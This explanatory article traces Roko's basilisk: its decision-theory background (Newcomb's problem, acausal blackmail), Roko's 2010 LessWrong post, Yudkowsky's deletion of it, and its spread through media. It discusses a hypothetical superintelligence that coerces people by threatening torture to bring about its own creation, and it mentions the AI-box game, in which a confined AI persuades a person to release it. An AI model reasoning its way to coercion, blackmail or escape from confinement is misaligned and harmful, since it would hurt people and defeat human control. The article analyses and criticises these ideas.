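# Roko's Basilisk: Threats of Simulated Punishment and Offers of Uploading

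## What is Roko's basilisk, and what ideas does it take for granted?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The AI might punish everyone who knew it could exist and did not help create it. In the best-known version, it creates simulated copies of those people and torments the copies. Anyone who foresees the punishment therefore has a reason to start helping now. The threat cannot influence people who have never heard of it, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. The idea became notorious for the resulting claim that merely learning of it puts a person in danger.

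Roko, a user of the community blog LessWrong, published the argument there in July 2010. The post differs from the popular version. An article on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical work on AI, quotes the passage in which Roko stated the threat. It applied to potential donors who knew about risks to humanity's survival and gave less than their whole disposable income to reducing them. In that passage, Roko wrote of punishment but didn't mention simulated copies. The AI in the post was also benevolent, which later retellings often leave out when they repeat the threat. Roko was arguing against building such an AI.

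The word "basilisk" came to the argument from science fiction. In European legend, a basilisk is a reptile whose glance kills. The British writer David Langford gave the legend a modern form in his 1988 short story "BLIT", about computer-generated images that the human brain cannot safely process and that kill anyone who sees them. A terrorist in the story stencils such an image on walls, wearing goggles that distort his sight to protect him. Langford later explained the idea in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, an article on his Ansible website. He had read about the faults of pattern-recognition software and about Gödel's theorem, in which a carefully built statement defeats a system of mathematical proof from the inside. He thought a carefully built picture might crash a brain.

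According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, the LessWrong user jimrandomh compared the argument to Langford's image in a comment on the original post. The comparison is loose, because Langford's image kills anyone who looks at it, while Roko's argument could harm only someone who had understood it. Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), one of the older stories in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Basilisks*, is a closer match. In it, a transmission from space destroys any mind intelligent enough to follow it. Outside fiction, the general term is "information hazard", meaning true or seemingly true information that can cause harm by being known or spread.

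### LessWrong's ideas about AI and minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for discussing how to reason better. He also worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his work there, he worried that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could destroy humanity without any malice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that has learned to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

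In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue a goal of the same name (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He started with the example of Fred, who asks for one of two boxes because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in the other box, so there is a good sense in which Fred wants that one. CEV extends this reasoning to everyone at once, and to moral questions as well as factual ones. The AI would act only where people's improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky had no procedure for working any of this out, and he labelled the central step "something complicated".

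Roko aimed his argument at CEV. A highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible, given how much good it could do. Roko argued that if it weighed that good against the suffering of a few people who had failed to help, it might decide that threatening them was worthwhile.

The popular version also relies on a view about minds that many LessWrong readers found natural. On this view, a mind is a pattern of activity that a computer could run as well as a brain can. A computer could therefore run an emulation, or upload, of a person by copying the structure and workings of their brain. The emulation would have the person's memories and character, and it would feel pain. An emulation needs a brain to copy, so if someone died long before the superintelligence arrived and nobody preserved their brain, the AI would have to work from letters, photographs, online posts and other surviving records.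 "Simulated copy" covers these reconstructions as well as full emulations. Many philosophers reject the pattern view, which the popular basilisk assumes without argument.

### Newcomb's problem

An obvious objection is that an AI that does not exist yet cannot do anything to anyone today, and by the time it exists, people alive today will already have helped or failed to help create it. Roko's response drew on a long dispute about how to choose when someone else has predicted the choice.

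The dispute goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present it with the usual sums in *Functional Decision Theory*. A woman can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, has already forecast her choice. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has left, and nothing can change the contents.

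The obvious way to compare the options is to use the predictor's record. If she takes only the closed box, there is a 99% chance that it contains the million, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 99% chance that she gets only $1,000 and a 1% chance that the predictor was wrong and she gets $1,001,000, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

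| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average with a 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With these sums, taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best, nevertheless recommends taking both boxes. Alignment Forum contributors call it the most popular theory among working decision theorists. The woman's choice has no effect on what is in the closed box. If she gives probability *p* to its being full, the closed box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her, and both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates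 this by supposing that the closed box has no back and that a friend is standing behind it. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, the woman is $1,000 richer if she takes both. A causal theorist would say that the $990,000 in the table comes from treating her choice as a cause of what is in the box when it is only evidence of it.

People who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while the others leave with a million. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison because the predictor pays according to what a person will do, however she decides, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Their reply seems right about the rules of the game, but it does not settle what to do once the boxes are filled and closed,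 and philosophers still disagree about that.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the alternative to CDT. Two players must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose the players are exact copies of each other, in separate rooms, who weigh the same considerations in the same way.

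A follower of CDT defects here too, because her choice does not affect what happens in the other room and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. But players who reason identically will choose identically, so only matching choices are possible, and mutual cooperation would pay each player $999,000 more than mutual defection.

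Under logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of every copy or accurate prediction of her reasoning. She therefore cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of herself. In Newcomb's problem she takes only the closed box, because the predictor bases its forecast on a model of her, which serves as a kind of copy.

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates this kind of link with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the other display shows before any signal could cross between the planets. Neither calculator affects the other. They agree because they are doing the same calculation. "Acausal" describes influence or bargaining that works through such a link, between agents who cannot affect each other physically and act only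 on predictions of each other. When the two copies cooperate from separate rooms, they cooperate acausally. This kind of link does not depend on distance or time, which is why the idea appealed to someone thinking about AIs that do not exist yet.

For an acausal link to exist between a living person and a future AI, one of them would have to model how the other thinks. A correlation is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion gives people both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, so smokers die of cancer more often. A logical decision theorist who enjoys smoking still smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and would be there whatever she decided.

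The family has three main members. Under timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed, an agent chooses as though she controlled the result of the computation she is carrying out, wherever else that computation runs. Under updateless decision theory, which grew out of the cryptographer Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), she picks the policy that is best overall across the situations she might meet and sticks to it even after learning which situation she is in. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published seven years after Roko's post, she treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result.

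Dai's post illustrates what "updateless" means with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor never errs. Before the toss, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing. An updateless agent therefore pays after heads, even though it can no longer gain anything by doing so. Roko's AI would need the same willingness to bear a cost for the sake of a policy.

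### Precommitment and threats

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may have no reason to perform when the time comes. A dieter who resolves in the morning to eat no biscuits can easily reconsider in the evening, when the biscuits are on the table. Keeping no biscuits in the house makes that harder. Yudkowsky imagines people who can go further and make resolutions that take effect automatically, with no chance to reconsider.

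People trading on the spot hardly need to bind themselves in advance. When a customer hands over money and a baker hands over bread, each wants to go through with the swap at that moment. A threat is different because the person making it may later have no reason to carry it out. Suppose a supplier threatens to sue over an unpaid bill of $50, and the lawsuit would cost him $2,000. He never has to sue if the customer pays, and suing after a refusal only makes him poorer. A customer who sees this will ignore the threat. It becomes believable if the supplier has bound himself to sue, say by giving his lawyer an irrevocable order to sue over every unpaid bill. Promises that fall due later can be hard to believe for the same reason, and binding oneself makes them believable too. As the Alignment Forum article notes, an agent who can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out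 a threat that leaves it worse off.

An AI that hasn't been built yet cannot precommit in the ordinary way, because the people it threatens make their choices before it can bind itself. Roko's argument therefore needs the logical decision theories. Agents that follow these theories don't need to bind themselves in advance, because they already act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act.

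The Alignment Forum article combines these ideas in an example with two such agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob exists, but she has his complete program and is certain that somebody will run it one day. The program makes Bob do things that Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she has not. Because Alice can read this, Bob seems able to threaten her before he exists. Bob can treat his decision as tied to hers, since she used an accurate model of him when she made it. Roko put the readers of LessWrong in Alice's place and a future superintelligence in Bob's.

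## What did Roko post in July 2010, and why was it deleted?

Four months before Roko's post, on 10 March 2010, the researcher Stuart Armstrong published "The Blackmail Equation" on LessWrong. It introduced acausal blackmail, in which people are blackmailed by agents they could never meet, as a consequence of timeless decision theory. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Armstrong was passing on what Yudkowsky had said at an SIAI workshop. Armstrong's February post, "The AI in a box boxes you", had suggested that the person under threat might be a simulation without knowing it. People later attached this idea to the basilisk, but Roko did not use it.

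By July, people at SIAI, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like the basilisk among themselves. RationalWiki's editors guess that the idea may have come from the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which one player pretends to be a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. A frightening argument is useful to the player pretending to be the AI.

On 22 July, Roko posted "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". He assumed that SIAI's work mattered more than anything else and asked how someone could give everything to it without feeling guilty about neglecting the people they loved. He mentioned an important figure in the field whose partner wanted them to do less of this work for the sake of the relationship. RationalWiki summarizes this as partners threatening to leave donors who gave away too much money, but admits in a footnote that Roko's sentence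 does not mention money.

On 23 July 2010, Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The title refers to a burden he had described the day before. The basilisk was only one part of the post.

### The argument

Roko wrote for people who already knew LessWrong's vocabulary, and he left several steps unstated. With those steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

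1. If the arrival of superintelligence goes well, the AI in charge will pursue CEV.
2. Such an AI would do so much good that it would accept the suffering of a few people in return for a better chance of coming into existence.
3. The AI decides acausally. It can act as if it had bound itself, before it existed, to punish certain people, and people alive today can foresee this.
4. Some people alive today know about existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, and would give more money to reduce those risks if they expected punishment for holding back.
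5. The AI would therefore punish people who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them.
6. Such punishment would be unjust, and it would fall on people who had tried to help while sparing people who had ignored the problem.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that pursues CEV.

The second step depends on very large numbers. RationalWiki's editors record an exchange in the comments with someone who thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko asked why the probability should be so small, and added that the 10^50 lives at stake could outweigh even those odds. On his figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10^48 lives on average. A one-in-a-billion chance of doing that would still save 10^39 lives on average, vastly more than the number of people who have ever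 lived. An AI that simply added up lives could use this reasoning to justify almost any cruelty to a few thousand donors.

It is much less clear that an AI pursuing CEV would add up lives like that. CEV is supposed to follow people's improved wishes, and most people do not want to be governed by torture. Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", so he seems to have assumed that CEV would turn out to be utilitarian, aiming only at the greatest total good. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption. According to the Alignment Forum article, his view is that torture and blackmail are themselves contrary to common human values.

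A donor who gave away nine-tenths of her disposable income would still fall short of the standard in the fifth step. Roko guessed that the punishment might fall on the less generous half of the people then working to reduce existential risk, and that their lives would become "a living hell", while people who were ignoring the subject would enjoy a world of plenty.

Knowing about the risks was enough to put someone in the group that the AI might punish, but Roko thought that knowing about the argument made things worse. Someone who had thought it through would have a better chance of simulating the AI's reasoning in her head, which would bring her a little closer to Alice's position in the Alice and Bob example. Roko added that if she then gave more money out of fear, the AI would be even more likely to punish her, presumably because she had shown that threats worked on her. Under his rule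 she could still escape by giving everything, so the person in most danger would be someone who understood the threat, felt pressure to give and still kept some money back.

The passages that RationalWiki's editors quote from the post do not mention simulated copies, but their paraphrase does. It describes an AI that simulates people to predict what they will do, then punishes the simulations to influence the originals. The editors may have been summarising something they did not quote. But they also added a reference to money to their summary of the 22 July post, so their paraphrase is weak evidence of what Roko wrote. His quoted words fit a simpler reading, in which donors live to see the superintelligence arrive and it punishes them in person. The six steps work no better or worse on that reading. The AI would need copies only if it arrived after the donors had died.

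### The lottery ticket

Roko's title refers to a way out for donors who did not want to give up everything. This depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length on LessWrong. According to this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of reality. If someone buys a lottery ticket, a version of her will therefore win in some branch.

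Roko proposed that a donor commit to giving all her winnings to work on AI, then buy a lottery ticket. In nearly every branch she loses only the price of the ticket. In a few she wins a fortune and gives it all away. Roko thought this would keep her side of the acausal bargain in every branch, including those where she lost. The full scheme also involved acausal trade with AIs in other branches that did not share human values. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

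The AI seems to have little reason to accept the ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and gives one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million. Averaged over all the branches, the donor's commitment brings in 50 cents. The threat was supposed to bring in her whole disposable income, say $20,000, so an AI that let her off for a lottery ticket would give up almost everything it made the threat to get. Roko could reply that a single huge donation might achieve things that many small ones could not, but it would have to achieve about 40,000 times as much per dollar to make up the difference.

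The scheme shows that Roko took the danger to himself seriously. He said so more directly in December 2010, when he returned to LessWrong under a new name and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He thought it unlikely that he had harmed himself, but put the probability at about 1 in 500.

### Which side Roko was on

Many later accounts present the basilisk as an attempt to frighten people into donating. Rob Bensinger corrected this in a 2015 LessWrong post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, using the original comments. When a commenter, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm SIAI's gates and would not bring in more money, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He added that SIAI should replace CEV with a goal that would not allow an AI to use negative incentives on people who were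 working to reduce existential risk.

Bensinger traced the mistake to a confusion about logic. Roko claimed that if people built an AI to pursue CEV, it would punish donors who held back. Someone who accepts that claim could conclude either that donors had better give more or, as Roko did, that nobody should build the AI. RationalWiki's editors described the basilisk as "an argument used" to get people to accept certain beliefs about AI, or even to donate money, but Bensinger noted that they gave no example of anyone using it that way. Other websites then repeated the description. A 2021 version of RationalWiki's article still has much the same description near the top, although further down the editors acknowledge that part of Roko's motive was to point out a flaw in CEV.

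The correction matters because, as Bensinger noted, accusing a man of using a bad philosophical argument to extort money is much more serious than saying he owned a blog where somebody once posted one. Anyone with a few points of "karma", a measure of other users' approval, could post on LessWrong, so the presence of Roko's argument there did not mean that Yudkowsky or anyone else endorsed it. Bensinger wrote that other users promptly rejected it.

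His statement that Roko was arguing for "the opposite" of donating is slightly overstated, though. Roko opposed one design for a friendly AI but still wanted people to reduce existential risk. The lottery scheme was advice to donors on how to satisfy the AI cheaply if somebody built it anyway. A hurried reader who saw a threat followed by a way to avoid it by paying could easily have mistaken the post for a demand.

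### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky responded with a furious comment, which the anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to 24 July. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering blackmail, because only thinking about them in sufficient detail could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He also briefly answered the argument itself, saying that people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

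In the same comment, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for banning the post. It could give people "horrible nightmares", which Roko had said one person at SIAI was already having, and it could give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone foolish enough to imagine them in detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary details, and he wasn't sure he knew them himself. But he also wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and many readers remembered that phrase better than his doubts.

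According to RationalWiki's chronology, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. He left a notice saying that the original post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would have justified removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and warned that he would ban further comments on it. Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there.

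The ban lasted more than five years. Moderators occasionally went through old threads and removed comments about the basilisk, leaving pages full of "comment deleted" markers. Some users alluded to it. In December 2010, one user tried to stop the deletions with a threat. He said that each time he saw the moderators censor a post, he would email right-wing bloggers, hoping to encourage harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. According to RationalWiki, people on LessWrong took him seriously and Yudkowsky did not give in. The threat was ordinary blackmail by a living person who could see whether it was working, and Yudkowsky followed the policy he had recommended to Roko.

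About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and discussed the subject there. LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015 and published a wiki page about the basilisk. In his post announcing the page, Bensinger told readers they were free to discuss the subject, although moderators could still remove particularly poor discussions.

### What Yudkowsky said he had feared

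In 2014, Yudkowsky gave a longer explanation on Reddit, which the Alignment Forum article reproduces. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He had been shocked that Roko immediately put the idea on the public internet despite believing it would cause future AIs to torture people who thought of it. Yudkowsky thought it was rotten to spread an idea that one believes will hurt whoever hears it, whether or not that belief is right.

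He also denied ever believing Roko's version. It was obvious to him that no AI pursuing CEV would torture people for having heard of the idea, so he dropped that part without thinking about it. He then considered the whole class of similar arguments about AIs with other goals, which did seem potentially dangerous to him. He forgot that readers outside his field would not make the same leap. They assumed from his reaction to Roko's post that he was afraid of what it described.

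Much of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 supports his later account of his motives, although he had reason to make them look better after the embarrassment. In his angry comment he wrote about "distant superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers", and he did not agree that an AI pursuing CEV would punish anyone. He expected a friendly AI to cancel out the effects of blackmail by others. He also doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, which fits his later account.

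The comment fits less well with the suggestion that only some unknown variant worried him. In a note to bystanders, he wrote that Roko had just done something that potentially gave superintelligences a greater motive to do extremely evil things. The word "hopefully" in the deletion notice also suggests that he had not completely ruled out the danger. He most likely thought Roko's scenario was wrong, but deleted the post before he had time to work out whether something close to it could be right. He had known about acausal blackmail since at least the SIAI workshop, which may be why he moved so quickly from Roko's example to the general problem.

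### Was deletion a sensible response?

Yudkowsky was trying to prevent two harms. The argument was already distressing at least one person, and somebody might find a version of it that worked. Both are information hazards, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A person frightened by a bad argument needs to hear what is wrong with it, but if a better version might exist, that explanation could show somebody how to repair the argument.

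Yudkowsky chose the response that suited the second harm. In 2014 he still held that experts on a possible information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails, in case there is a repair they have not foreseen. This is reasonable for something like a weapon recipe, where a correction could supply a missing step and few people suffer from not hearing it. But some of Roko's readers were already worried and needed the correction.

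Deleting Roko's post also removed the arguments against it. RationalWiki's editors complain that the comments under the post contained extensive refutations, and that later discussions the moderators removed were full of counterarguments. The deleted thread had included Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail. The editors say they created their article after distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help, because RationalWiki was about the only place on the internet that discussed the idea. The editors were unfriendly to LessWrong, and their article is often mocking. But their complaint does not depend on their opinion of the site, since Yudkowsky's notice ruled out any further discussion.

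Bensinger criticised the deletion on different grounds. If it seemed plausible that somebody could repair Roko's argument, he argued, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko loudly on a public thread. If it did not seem plausible, or stopped seeming plausible after some thought, then keeping the ban in place for five years was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. Yudkowsky came to agree with much of this, and later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

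A quieter removal might have worked better. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, one commenter argued that people overestimate how often censorship fails because they never hear about it when it succeeds. His example was a technology forum on Reddit where an automatic filter removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter replied that active users would soon realise something was wrong. As the first commenter recognised, his example is not much help in Roko's case, because many people had already read and answered the post before it disappeared. Yudkowsky could have asked Roko privately to withdraw it, but some readers would still have wondered where it had gone.

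Another option was to leave the post alone. One reader quoted the new wiki page's lesson that anyone with a serious information hazard should be careful about visibly suppressing it, because suppression attracts attention. The reader thought it would be better to carry on as though no hazard existed or, preferably, to work on a defence. For an argument as weak as Roko's, leaving the post up seems right, at least once somebody has checked that the argument is weak. That would have kept the refutations where frightened readers could find them and given outsiders no reason to think that LessWrong was hiding something.

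None of this was obvious in the first few hours. Yudkowsky had a report of someone in distress, a growing thread and an argument built on his own unfinished theory. Taking the post down while he thought would have been defensible, and it would have done little harm if he had restored the discussion a week later or replaced it with a short explanation of why the threat fails. The long ban is harder to defend because he left frightened readers without that explanation for four years. When he finally explained the main obstacles in 2014, he did so "with some reluctance", in case somebody used the explanation to repair the argument.

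## How did a deleted forum post become widely known?

The argument spread slowly at first. For some months after the deletion, people alluded to it as "the Forbidden Post". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the LessWrong user cousin_it coined the present name in early 2011, but it only began trending on Google in late 2012. In July 2012, when Nitasha Tiku wrote about New York's futurists for the news site Betabeat, LessWrong members were still reluctant to mention the basilisk aloud. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross discussed it on his blog in February 2013.

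Two days after Stross's post, a blogger at Rough Beast published *Roko's basilisk*, which quotes a summary of the argument. The summary probably came from an early version of RationalWiki's article, written while LessWrong's ban was in force, because its wording is very close to a 2021 copy of that article. It already differed from Roko's argument, in which the AI would have left people alone if they had never thought about existential risk. In the summary, the AI may punish anyone who fails to help it, and the punishment is worse for people who knew how important the task was.

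The summary also describes the victim as a simulation and claims that timeless decision theory treats punishing the simulation as equivalent to punishing the person. This confuses a theory of how to choose with a claim about personal identity. Someone could accept all of timeless decision theory and still deny that a copy of her is her.

On 15 June 2014, a member of the discussion site MetaFilter started a thread called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The member joked in the opening post that newcomers might now face eternal torture by a friendly AI, in the form of a perfect simulation. Half an hour later, another member explained that you cannot know whether you are the original or the simulation, so you had better behave. A minute after that, a third pasted Armstrong's story of the boxed AI, which Roko had not used. A fourth thought it odd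 that people who feared such an AI weren't trying to stop anyone from building it, apparently unaware that Roko had recommended doing so.

### Slate and xkcd

The basilisk reached a much larger public on 17 July 2014, when the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. Auerbach opened with a mock warning that reading on might commit the reader to an eternity of torment. He called the AI "evil" and "godlike" in the first paragraph and "somewhat malevolent" a few paragraphs later. In his account, it would resurrect any victims who died and torment them again. He gave no indication that Roko had been writing about an AI designed to carry out humanity's improved wishes, or that Roko had wanted nobody to build it.

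Auerbach also added to the argument the possibility that the reader is already in a simulation. He described the basilisk offering a version of Newcomb's boxes in which a person who declines to devote her life to building the AI gets eternal torment. Roko had reported that one person at SIAI had nightmares, but Auerbach wrote that Roko had given nightmares to several LessWrong users and brought them "to the point of breakdown".

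Unlike many later writers, he correctly explained that Yudkowsky was censoring the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he believed the basilisk existed or ever would.

Four months later the basilisk appeared in xkcd, Randall Munroe's popular webcomic about science and technology. In the strip, a man opens a box containing a superintelligent AI, and the AI frightens him into putting it back. The basilisk is mentioned only in the text that appears when a reader hovers over the image, where the speaker describes a plan to build an AI that would forever torture anyone who had not mocked "the Roko's Basilisk people".

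*1450*, the page about the strip on the fan site explain xkcd, offers two readings of Munroe's phrase. He may have been inventing a rival basilisk, identical to the first except that it punishes the other side, so that the two threats amount to mutually assured destruction. Or he may have thought that some people were trying to build Roko's AI, which the page calls a well-known misconception. Either way, a very large readership learned from his phrase that there were basilisk people to make fun of.

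LessWrong's members discussed the strip in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One noted that RationalWiki's page was firmly at the top of Google's results. Another was annoyed that many readers would first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside a speculative idea that the comic invited them to mock. A third suggested that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise money. Yudkowsky posted a long attack on RationalWiki in Reddit's xkcd forum, where, as one LessWrong member pointed out, nobody had mentioned the site before he did. Moderators removed his post as inflammatory and later restored an edited version.

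### Grimes, Musk and television

The Canadian musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her 2015 song "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as a bit like Marie Antoinette but also doomed to eternal torture by an AI, so in her version the basilisk was the victim. In 2018 Elon Musk made the same pun on Twitter and contacted her about it. Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke, and the two began a relationship.

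Celebrity reporters now had to explain acausal blackmail. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compared the reader's position with Newcomb's problem, and described a choice between helping and stalling an "omnipotent" basilisk. Roko's AI had wanted a donor's whole disposable income, but according to the press release for Grimes's song "We Appreciate Power" later that year, listening to the song was enough to make future AI overlords less likely to delete the listener's offspring.

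Television writers used the idea too. In a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle agrees to work on a new AI because "our digital overlords" will punish those who did not help them. Roko rejected this conclusion, and Gilfoyle reaches it without copies or decision theory. "Plaything", a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror*, refers to the basilisk.

RationalWiki's editors list many more works, but some only resemble the basilisk. In *Black Mirror*'s "White Christmas", for instance, people torment digital copies of other people to make the copies obey, but no future AI is trying to bring about its own creation. Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* comes closer, with a society that tortures simulations of the dead to encourage good behaviour among the living.

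By the 2020s, several versions of the basilisk were circulating. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) made the AI benevolent again and replaced the simulation with a clone. A statistics blogger's July 2026 post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, repeated the software commentator Carl Brown's description of the basilisk as a "belief". Brown had taken his summary from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Albert Burneko gave another version in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026).

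| Version | The AI | Whom it punishes | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko, 2010 | Benevolent | Donors who knew the risks and held money back | "A living hell"; the quoted passages mention no copies |
| *Silicon Valley*, 2018 | All-powerful | People who did not help it gain power | Not stated |
| *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk*, 2020 | Benevolent | People who do not help to build it | Torture of a clone |
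| Chivers, as quoted in 2026 | A future AI called "Basilisk" | People who did not work hard enough to create it | Billions of subjective years of torture for a perfect copy |
| Burneko, 2026 | Sentient and omnipotent | People who foresaw it and opposed it or refused to take part | Not stated |

The science-writing blog Last Word on Nothing mentions some offshoots in which the AI invents time travel and abducts people from their own past. Time travel would make both the copies and the decision theory unnecessary, since the AI could punish the original person directly.

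### Did the ban make it famous?

The usual explanation for the basilisk's fame is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The dates fit only a weaker version of this, because interest did not jump when the post was deleted in 2010. The name took more than two years to show up in Google Trends, and most of the attention before 2014 came from blogs, technology reporters and forums whose members already liked science fiction. The largest audiences arrived in 2014, after Yudkowsky had opened his uncensored thread on Reddit.

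The ban still seems to have mattered a lot. RationalWiki's editors point out that LessWrong users posted many silly extrapolations from the site's ideas, which other users almost always downvoted and ignored. Outsiders never heard of those posts. The comparison is imperfect, because few of them can have involved a threat of torture, and a frightening story spreads easily without a ban. But the ban led distressed readers to write to RationalWiki, which produced the article that many later accounts relied on. It also kept LessWrong from publishing a competing explanation. In November 2014 one LessWrong member granted that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the argument, but thought Yudkowsky could hardly object to people learning about it there after he had censored it on his own site.

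The ban also gave journalists a better story than the argument alone could have. Auerbach built his article around Yudkowsky's outburst. Eleven years later, the popular-science site IFLScience was still promoting the basilisk as a banned thought experiment in its article *Roko's basilisk*, which described the five-year ban as brief. In *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, a discussion of press coverage, one LessWrong user instead blamed advertising, saying that any website funded by it could be sure of traffic from LessWrong if it published something about the basilisk or called the community a cult.

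The post would probably have stayed as obscure as others on the forum without the ban, which made the basilisk a minor legend among people who followed such topics. A magazine, a comic and a celebrity romance then brought it to a wider audience.

### Religion, or a community of believers?

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the affair as an example of implicit religion, commitments that take a religious form among people who consider themselves secular. She announced the work in a 2016 blog post, *Dont read this post*. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, how the community reacted, and how people came to expect the "Singularity", the arrival of superintelligence, to be a being with its own wishes. Singler found it significant that this happened among people who set out to perfect human reason and saw religion as its opposite.

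Roko's scenario resembles religious belief in that an almost all-knowing judge condemns people after death according to whether they served it. It also has the structure of Pascal's wager. RationalWiki draws a closer parallel with the view, held by many Christian and Islamic theologians, that people who never heard the true religion may be saved, while those who heard it and rejected it go to hell. Roko's AI likewise spares people who never heard of it.

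However, people can take different attitudes to ideas that share a structure. Believers in hell generally think that God exists whatever they do, whereas the basilisk will exist only if people build it, so people can escape the threat by not building it. And most of the people who discussed Roko's argument rejected it. Singler's description fits the wider hope and dread about superintelligence on LessWrong better than the basilisk itself. Bensinger thought that outsiders had been too ready to treat unfamiliar ideas as versions of familiar religious ones.

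Auerbach was harsher. He wrote that many LessWrong users believed the singularity would bring about the machine equivalent of God, and he thought messianic ambition, a conviction of one's own infallibility and a lot of money made a bad combination. He worried less about the basilisk than about people who thought they had risen above conventional morality. His evidence was Yudkowsky's view that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than letting a vast enough number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. The example is fair because Roko's AI relied on the same kind of arithmetic, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted Roko's conclusion.

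Auerbach claimed that at least some members believed every step. Bensinger replied in 2015 that Auerbach had passed over the question of how many LessWrong users, if any, believed in the basilisk, an important question for an article about their fear of it. He thought the idea that the argument had a hold over some community was a myth that outsiders had pieced together from rumours and half-understood forum logs. He put much of the blame on the ban, which had left members little chance to say what they thought. LessWrong's own wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, also reports that users broadly rejected the argument.

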